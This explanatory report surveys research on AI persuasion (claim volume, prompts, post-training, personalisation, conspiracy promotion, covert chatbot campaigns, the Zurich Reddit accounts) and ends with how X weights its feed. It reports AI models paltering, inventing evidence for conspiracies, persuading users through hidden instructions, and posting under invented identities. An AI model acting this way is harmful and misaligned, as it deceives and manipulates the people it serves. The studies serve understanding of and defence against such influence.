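Two further analyses suggest that the number of claims helps explain why AI persuades. When the researchers included the number of claims and the number of words in the same statistical model, claims had the stronger link with persuasion. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining gap between AI and human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero. However, they did not randomise the number of claims in each conversation, so interested participants may have asked more questions, heard more claims as a result, and also been easier to persuade.

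Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims would persuade. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Listeners may instead treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. If persuasion depended on finding the right argument, an AI that knew the listener in advance should do much better, but experiments on personal data suggest that it does only slightly better. If people just count arguments, false ones should work about as well as true ones, which fits the researchers' finding that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with persuasion.

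*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) seems at first to contradict the emphasis on volume. The researchers had an AI argue with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and varied one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. When they told the AI to be brief, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 18 claims instead of 26, yet belief fell by 13.8 points. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

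The brief version was not detectably less persuasive, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. In the British contest, cutting claims from 37 to 12 reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If equal proportional cuts have equal effects, going from 26 claims to 18 should reduce it by about 1.5 points. The experiment with the brief version had little chance of detecting a difference that small, so the two studies are compatible. Factual argument seems to account for most of the persuasion, and after the first dozen or so claims, each further one probably adds little.

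The amount of information may also explain part of why conversation persuades more than a single message. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report experiments with British adults in which talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. But a nine-minute conversation can contain far more than 200 words. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a single message answering the believer's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

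Style explains less of the AI's lead. In the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers attributed part of its advantage to emphatic wording. But in the British contests, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans and also hedged less, and adjusting for both did not reduce its lead. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or attentive questions did no better than those who relied on facts. The AI may also supply more useful information. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. A UBC researcher attributed much of GPT-4's success to practical help, such as naming vegan brands or suitable universities.

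### Training, prompts and model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025) had 76,977 people talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They checked the 466,769 factual claims that the models made.

The researchers gave the models eight prompts. A basic one ("Be as persuasive as you can") shifted opinions by 8.3 points. One that told the model to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Prompts based on well-known psychological techniques were less successful. The basic prompt shifted opinions more than prompts that told the model to recast an argument in the listener's moral terms or to imitate deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judgement and exchange personal experiences.

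The largest gains, of up to 51%, came from post-training, which developers use to make a model behave in a chosen way after it has learned from general text. In the most effective method the researchers tried themselves, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, a second model predicted how persuasive each would be, and the persuader sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that openly available models achieved without it, but only 0.6 points to the 9.8 that commercial models achieved. Training models to imitate successful past conversations added 0.3 points, which may be due to chance.

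Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the reverse. They showed 835 Americans short texts on ten political issues. Training the model on examples of persuasive writing increased the texts' effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and a further stage that taught it to prefer more persuasive texts added nothing. But they had started with a small model that they had already trained on conspiracy websites, so the examples may mostly have undone the damage from that training. GPT-4's texts also worked no better than neutral ones, a result so different from those of other studies that the experiment was probably a poor test of persuasion.

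A model's post-training can affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing in a model's initial training would make it 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, were 3.5 points apart. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI has not published the details of its post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which part of it made the difference.

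Model size seems to matter even less for single messages. Bocconi University describes a 2025 study by Paul Röttger, Kobi Hackenburg and others in which nearly 26,000 Americans read messages from 24 models. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic. The smallest models failed to meet that standard, while any competent model could write a decent 200-word message.

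Small models that persuade well make it harder for a few large companies to act as gatekeepers. With the reply-selection method, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hobbyists can run models of that size on a laptop, without the safeguards that companies build into their own services.

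### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt, up from fewer than 10. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points with the same prompt. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the older one.

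The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The errors may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from the comparison across all conditions, where conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. The errors most likely arise because a model pushed for more and more facts keeps making claims after it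 runs out of accurate ones.

If so, models can become more persuasive without making more false claims. Training on past conversations made models nearly 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the later contests with human persuaders, some AI models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate. Listeners' reactions gave developers little reason to prefer accurate models, because inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

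### Do instructions to use facts always help?

Chen and colleagues compared the same information prompt used in the *Science* study with a plain instruction to persuade. They found no overall benefit from the information prompt in either of their two experiments. The table gives the percentage-point rise in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

| Model family | First experiment: plain prompt | First experiment: information prompt | Second experiment: plain prompt | Second experiment: information prompt |
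|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini | 16.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT | 17.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok | 14.8 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be due to chance. GPT did worse with the prompt in both experiments, which used different models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), so its result is less likely to be chance.

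To find out why, Chen and colleagues had another model rate how prominent each of ten strategies was in 4,790 conversations. The use of named sources and numbers had no relationship with opinion change. Suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship with it, and GPT-5 made many more of them under the plain prompt. But a chatbot may well suggest action only after someone has been persuaded, and argue hardest with people who are not changing their minds. The researchers warn against treating these correlations as causes.

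These results are weaker evidence against the volume explanation than they seem, because the researchers rated how prominent the evidence was and did not count claims. GPT-5 may have made many claims without being told to. The results do show that telling a model to use facts does not reliably make every model more persuasive. They also suggest that the contests with debaters and canvassers may have understated how persuasive some GPT models can be, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave every model in the policy debates the information prompt.

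### What personal data adds

Many people first heard of personalised political persuasion through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that claimed to have targeted individual voters in 2016. In theory, a language model could do this far better by writing a different argument for every voter.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. They put each participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations labelled with such details, and used the details to choose between possible replies. The training data also included facts such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

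Other researchers have reported much larger benefits from personalisation. Dalmiere and colleagues summarise four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which messages ChatGPT matched to people's preferences were significantly more influential than unmatched ones. The GPT-4 debate study also seemed to show a large benefit before its authors corrected the calculation. However, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports experiments in which highly customised messages worked no better than one basic argument.

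Sample size probably explains much of this disagreement. Detecting a gain of half a point takes tens of thousands of participants. A study of several hundred people will usually miss a gain that small, and any significant gain it does find will usually be an overestimate. The studies also covered different topics. Matz and colleagues studied topics such as exercise and charitable giving, where personal taste may matter more than in an argument about tax.

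A conversation also reveals much of what a file of personal data would. Someone who spends nine minutes discussing a policy will normally say what bothers them about it, and the AI can respond to that without knowing their age or how they vote. The experiments therefore measured how much advance information helps an AI that is already adapting to each person. Tailoring can help only to the extent that people respond to different arguments, and the small gain suggests that on most policies people respond to much the same arguments. The experiments did not test an assistant that has known its user for months.

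### Arguing back less

All these explanations concern what the AI writes, but the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino looked at the listener. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. In both groups, a language model wrote every reply and argued against the participant's initial view.

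People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had described AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having a fixed one built in. Tomaino suggests that people see little point in arguing with something they think can't be convinced, so they produce fewer objections, which makes the opposing argument more persuasive.

Other work offers some support for this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that listeners contradicted the persuader in 29.2% of conversations with an AI and 38.9% of those with a human, although the AI conversations came from four experiments and the human ones from only one. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research in which people were more willing to listen to an opposing political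 view when they thought it came from an AI.

Other experiments found no such effect, or the opposite one. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved in a debate were more critical of its arguments. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which an AI was just as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories when they thought it was human. Labelling political messages as AI-written also made little difference. Perhaps a listener's readiness to argue matters most for questions of taste, where neither side has much evidence to offer, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

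Tomaino's mechanism can explain only part of the AI's lead over debaters, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person, though some must have guessed. The slowed-down AI seemed more human and persuaded less, as Tomaino's mechanism would predict, but it also delivered a third as much information.

### Whether truth has an advantage

If AI persuades by supplying facts, one might hope it works best for the side with more of them. In an early and encouraging study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. This surprised psychologists who had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and were therefore nearly immune to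 evidence. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warned at the time that others could use the same technique to spread conspiracy theories.

Costello and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the AI moved people towards the theory about as far as it moved others away.

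In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate information. It was as good as before at arguing against conspiracy theories but much worse at arguing for them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it started presenting the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's.

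That remaining 64% limits what fact-checking can do. The model selected suggestive facts, left out their context and placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false, which psychologists call paltering. Someone checking such an argument claim by claim may find nothing to correct. Even in the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracy theories raised belief by about 11 points.

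The fourth experiment tested four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. In this small group, models with a higher share of false claims were not more persuasive. Of the claims made for the theories, 41% of Claude's were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that developers can build a capable model that resists this use, though most had not done so as of early 2026.

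Truth had some advantages. Conversations that argued against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief. They also had much more effect on what people said they would post online. The proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one against it rose by 22.2. After conversations promoting a theory, willingness to share supporting posts rose by only 4 to 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, an increase that may be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they half-believe in private. However, the posts were hypothetical, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

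When the researchers corrected the AI's false claims straight after the conversation, participants' belief typically dropped below where it had started. Outside an experiment, someone who has just been persuaded in a private conversation with a chatbot is unlikely to receive a tailored correction a minute later. The researchers also chose people who were undecided to begin with.

Experience may also offer some protection. People who used AI often were harder to persuade in either direction, while those who trusted it more were easier to persuade. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that models that spread falsehoods will lose people's trust and so become less persuasive. The quiz experiment supports this, since Claude became less persuasive after people had caught it defending wrong answers. But those people could catch it because they were confident of the right answer.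 On most political questions listeners can't check a model this way, and in the British contests they could barely tell an accurate persuader from an inaccurate one.

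## Why laboratory persuasion shrinks in ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen. Fears about AI and democracy concern whole populations, most of whom will never sit down for such a conversation. For a persuasive chatbot to sway an electorate, four things have to be true:

1. AI changes the views of people who talk with it about a topic.
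2. Enough people have such conversations.
3. The change lasts until it matters, for instance until polling day.
4. Rival persuaders do not cancel it.

A chatbot's effect on an electorate is its effect per person multiplied by the share of voters it reaches and the share of the effect that lasts, so one small factor is enough to make the total small. If a hypothetical chatbot moves people by 14 points on a 0 to 100 scale and talks with 1% of voters, the average voter moves by 0.14 points. If a seventh of that effect lasts until polling day, about the share Hackenburg and colleagues found after five to ten months, the average falls to 0.02 points. It falls to zero if a rival reaches an equal audience with an equally persuasive chatbot.

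Making this chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the lasting shift from 0.02 points to 0.04. Getting half of all voters to talk with it would raise the shift to a full point. Simon likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive.

### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of the argument outside the laboratory, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial products, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of the 4,423 who enrolled, 3,160 entered the main experiment.

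For four weeks, participants used an ordinary version of the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. People who already used another AI could import a file of their preferences. The researchers wanted participants to know and trust the chatbot before it tried to influence them, and average trust rose slightly.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 1,422 participants to a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Over the next eight weeks, it could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty. The other 1,738 participants kept the unmodified chatbot, and the researchers assigned 632 of them to have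 a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end. The experiment therefore measured both covert persuasion in daily use and the open persuasion usually tested in laboratories.

The researchers had chosen UBI to give the chatbot a good chance, because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into many conversations about money and work. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. Even so, only a third of the covert group had encountered UBI after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI.

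| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude change (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Increase in "trying to persuade me" rating (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in "felt biased" rating (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |
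| Typical number of words about UBI per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

The open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and only on a preregistered one-sided test. The one-point change in support for monthly payments could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points). None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed a detectable effect.

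### How much of the gap exposure explains

The figure of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including people to whom it never mentioned UBI, with everyone who was not. This is the right figure for predicting what a company would gain by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions, since the company could not make its users talk about the economy either. But it understates the effect on people who encountered the argument.

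The obvious way to find that effect would be to pick out the participants who heard an argument about UBI and compare them with the rest. But people who ask a chatbot about jobs and taxes probably differ from people who ask it for recipes. Velez and colleagues instead estimated a complier average causal effect, which is the effect on people who heard the argument because of their assignment. Assignment raised the share of participants who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is below 60% because the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing its side.) If the instruction influenced only those people, the average for the whole group is their share multiplied by the effect on them:

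0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

The researchers therefore estimate the complier effect at 0.068 standard deviations, which matches the overall effect apart from rounding. This estimate depends on the assumption that the covert chatbot changed attitudes only through conversations in which it argued its side. If a neutral mention of UBI also changed attitudes, 0.068 is slightly too high.

Reaching everyone would therefore only have doubled the effect, to about a fifth of what one open conversation achieved. Lack of exposure explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap. The most likely explanation for the remaining factor of five is that the chats contained much less argument. A couple of sentences about UBI in a chat about household budgets make far fewer claims than a conversation devoted to the subject, and the number of claims per conversation seems to matter a good deal for AI persuasion.

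Timing probably explains some of the difference too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, while most covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among participants whose chats had offered an opening to mention UBI in the previous 24 hours, the complier effect was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Participants' own choice of topics put them in this group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

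The third of participants whose earlier chats had contained the most openings for persuasion went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views did not visibly move any further. Both averages are very low, so we can infer little from them about a chatbot that raises a subject every day.

### Covert persuasion when the topic does come up

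Despite this weak result, a chatbot can persuade people who don't know it is taking a side. In a pilot before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to defend social media's effects on mental health with half the participants and to give a balanced account with the other half. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert UBI campaign.

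The pilot is also the best evidence on whether covert persuasion lasts. Its effect fell to 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the UBI experiment, researchers planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. It is therefore unknown whether the effects of many small nudges last longer than the effect of one conversation.

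### What users noticed

Compared with the control group, participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and as trying harder to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were all between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Because they are averages, a few people may have become very suspicious while most noticed nothing. Trust in the platform did not fall, and there was no detectable drop in the number of messages participants sent, although they were paid $4 a week for their conversations, which gave them a reason to stay.

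The covert approach was about a tenth as persuasive as the open conversation and about a twelfth as noticeable. On these figures, a company would gain very little by being subtle. Velez and colleagues argue that companies face an unattractive choice, because a chatbot that pushes harder will persuade more people but also drive more of them away. They mention that one day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A covert campaign would also appear in the chatbot's replies, so outsiders could detect it by regularly sending the same questions and comparing the answers.

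The commercial argument is weaker than the argument about detection, because users who find a chatbot slightly biased may still keep using it if it is the best at writing code or comes with their phone.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

A chatbot has its best chance of influencing someone's vote when that person raises politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in the broadest sense, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which defined politics more narrowly, found that it made up about half a percent of conversations in April and May, the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political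 conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

Figures like these can make exposure look rarer than it is because they count conversations rather than people. If someone has 200 chatbot conversations during an autumn and one is about a ballot measure, only 0.5% of their conversations are political, but they have still been exposed. In the UBI experiment, the subject came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, but 60% of the group's members encountered it.

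Exposure also rises around elections, when it matters most. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations about politics by about a fifth. The general election had a far larger effect. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures.

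The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such voter, a Californian Democrat who faced 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which of them best matched his values. Campaigns have noticed this kind of use and started publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. To succeed, a campaign doesn't need the chatbot to be persuasive or the company that runs it to cooperate.

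It is harder to say how much ordinary chatbots persuade people when nobody has told them to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found a recognised persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. But the most common technique was an appeal to logic, which would cover most competent explanations. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

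### Campaigns looking for someone to talk to

A campaign that wants conversations with undecided voters has to seek them out. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with an AI. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two. Most of the others probably scrolled past without considering the offer. The researchers calculated that, at that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes.

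Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for a video advertisement, but the comparison depends on an assumption that strongly favours the chatbot. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest answer for the advertisement but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the advertisement would change the votes of 0.7% of viewers at 5 cents a view, or about $7 per persuaded voter, which is much less than the chatbot's cost.

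Text messages are a cheaper way to start conversations, and campaigns used AI to send them in the 2026 midterms. A partner in Vector Political, which sells the service, gave figures for the first half of the year in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. Between 5% and 10% of people replied, and 10% to 20% of those exchanged ten or more texts, so 0.5% to 2% of recipients had a conversation that long. This is close to the response to the Meta advertisement, even though the firm has an incentive to quote its best numbers.

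Much of this texting is closer to opinion research than to persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that record what voters care about and only in some cases try to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who dislikes AI but wanted voters to feel that his campaign was listening. In April a Republican operative told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026) that AI agents would eventually phone voters to persuade them. However, the vendors' figures count replies and don't measure whether anyone changed their vote.

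### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers in Zurich avoided the recruitment problem by using a forum where people were already arguing. They secretly ran accounts that posted comments written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. OpenAI had earlier placed the same model at about the 78th percentile, but in that test contractors only rated its arguments.

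The accounts invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch calls the study unethical but more realistic than a laboratory experiment, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie.

He is right about the lying, but the forum is a very unusual audience. Its members have asked to hear the other side, so getting their attention is hardly a problem. A high rank among the forum's users also doesn't show how far anyone's opinion moved or how long the change lasted. The experiment is better evidence about where covert persuasion could work. Fake people can join conversations that are already under way, and the poor response to a Facebook advertisement doesn't show how many people they could reach.

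Linch and Tadepalli both play down AI's influence outside the laboratory, partly because they have not seen large effects. This is reasonable evidence against mass conversion, which would be hard to miss, but weaker evidence against small or hidden influence, because hardly anyone is measuring it and the people responsible will not advertise it.

### Rivals, discrediting and warnings

In an election, each side can buy the same tools. If their conversations are equally persuasive and reach equally many people, the average effect is zero, even though many individuals have changed their minds. Competition protects people less when the persuader is the company that runs the chatbot, because no rival takes part in a private conversation. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also conjectures, without data, that when AI systems argue against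 each other, one may be unable to catch another's lies. Nobody seems to have tested how people's views change when rival chatbots try to persuade them over several weeks.

Discrediting a chatbot may be easier than out-arguing it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, showed people short messages suggesting that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party. These people argued back more, and the chatbot's effect on their beliefs was 28% smaller. The chatbot was correcting mistaken beliefs, so the messages made people less receptive to accurate information. A party that wanted its supporters to ignore an honest chatbot could use the same method.

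A neutral warning also reduces persuasion, at least for a few minutes. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 then argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding a statement of which side the model would take made no detectable further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

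Halving the effect meant an average reduction of about 2 points on the 0 to 100 scale. Participants read the warning just before the conversation and gave their opinions just after it. People who see the same notice every day may start to ignore it, as they do cookie banners. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also makes people less persuaded by accurate arguments about matters of fact, but the ChatGPT result suggests that it might.

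Merely labelling a message as AI-written had made little difference in earlier experiments. The two findings would both make sense if people care less about whether a machine wrote a message than about whether it was meant to influence them. Knowing about a motive does not fully protect people, though, as the election experiments showed. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises other work in which people who recognised a chatbot's political bias were hardly less influenced by it.

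### When small effects could matter

Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. They compare it to the effect of campaign advertising on how favourably voters see a candidate, which is also small, though campaigns still pay for it. A company that runs a chatbot would not have to pay for its audience. But the researchers expect covert persuasion to work less well on a familiar and divisive issue, or in a prominent race, than it did on UBI.

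The researchers also deliberately kept their instruction mild. A determined company could train its model to be persuasive, make its search tool favour certain sources, slant answers on many topics at once, or continue for years with users whose histories it knows. Each of these might increase the effect, and most would give auditors more to find, but the experiment tested only one level of covert pressure.

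Larger effects seem more likely to come from growth in exposure than from growth in skill. The sociologist Robb Willer thinks human persuadability may already be nearer its ceiling than its floor, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*. Chatbot use for elections, by contrast, is clearly growing. In the weeks before the 2024 presidential election, election-related activity accounted for just over 1% of use of Anthropic's products, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. That figure includes business customers and covers several weeks, so it is not directly comparable with the 5% on Election Day 2026, but the difference is large.

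The four premises come closest to all being true in low-profile elections. Someone who asks a chatbot about a judicial race has sought out the exposure and probably has no firm opinion. If they ask on Election Day, the effect has to last only until they vote. Few competing messages will have reached them, since hardly anyone advertises in such races. A few hundred votes may decide the result. The UBI experiment can't show how much influence a biased chatbot would have in these races, because most of its participants had not asked about UBI and none had a decision to make.

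## What recommendation systems optimise, and whether engagement shows what people want

A persuasive chatbot has to wait until someone starts a conversation and raises a suitable topic, whereas a social media feed's recommendation system chooses nearly everything the user sees. Most of these systems are optimised largely for engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as clicks, likes, comments, viewing time and return visits. The usual defence is that people engage with what they want, which would mean that a feed that holds someone for two hours has probably served them well. If that defence is wrong, the person may have stayed only because the feed was hard to leave.

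### How software builds a feed

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example. X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

X (2026) explains in the notes to its code how it builds a user's feed. When a user requests the feed, software first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find these, a model turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The software then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts.

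Next, a model uses the user's past behaviour to predict how they would react to each remaining post. It estimates the probability of each of 15 reactions, including liking, replying, watching a video, blocking the author and reporting the post. X has removed the features its engineers had written by hand to identify relevant posts, so a post's place in the feed depends mainly on these predictions.

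A formula combines the predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The Σ means that the software multiplies each reaction's probability by its weight and adds up the results. The company sets the weights, which are negative for unwelcome reactions such as reporting the post. The software then adjusts the scores and shows the highest-scoring posts first. One adjustment lowers a post's score if its author already has another post in the feed, so that a single account can't fill the screen.

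The user then reacts to some posts and scrolls past others. Both responses become data for later predictions, and engineers regularly retrain such models on them. The data doesn't include how users would have reacted to posts they were never shown.

### Why the weights matter

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, both chances are 4%. If a like and a comment count equally, A wins:

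A: 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11
B: 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08

If a comment counts ten times as much as a like, B wins easily:

A: 0.10 + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20
B: 0.04 + (10 × 0.04) = 0.44

The predictions about the user are the same in both cases, but B ranks above A once a comment counts for more than two likes. Post A might be a friend's holiday photograph and post B a rude remark about cyclists, so the choice of weight affects what the platform is like to use.

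In the working weights that X published in August 2026, a reply also counts ten times as much as a like. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a link to the post. Pressing "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, and reporting a post has a weight of −234.

In X's ranking code, the weight on a report is negative and 468 times the size of the weight on a like. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will react that way. The chance of a report is on average less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so the weight has to be large for reports to have some effect. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.05 to the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.023. Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468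 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them.

### From clicks to watch time to comments

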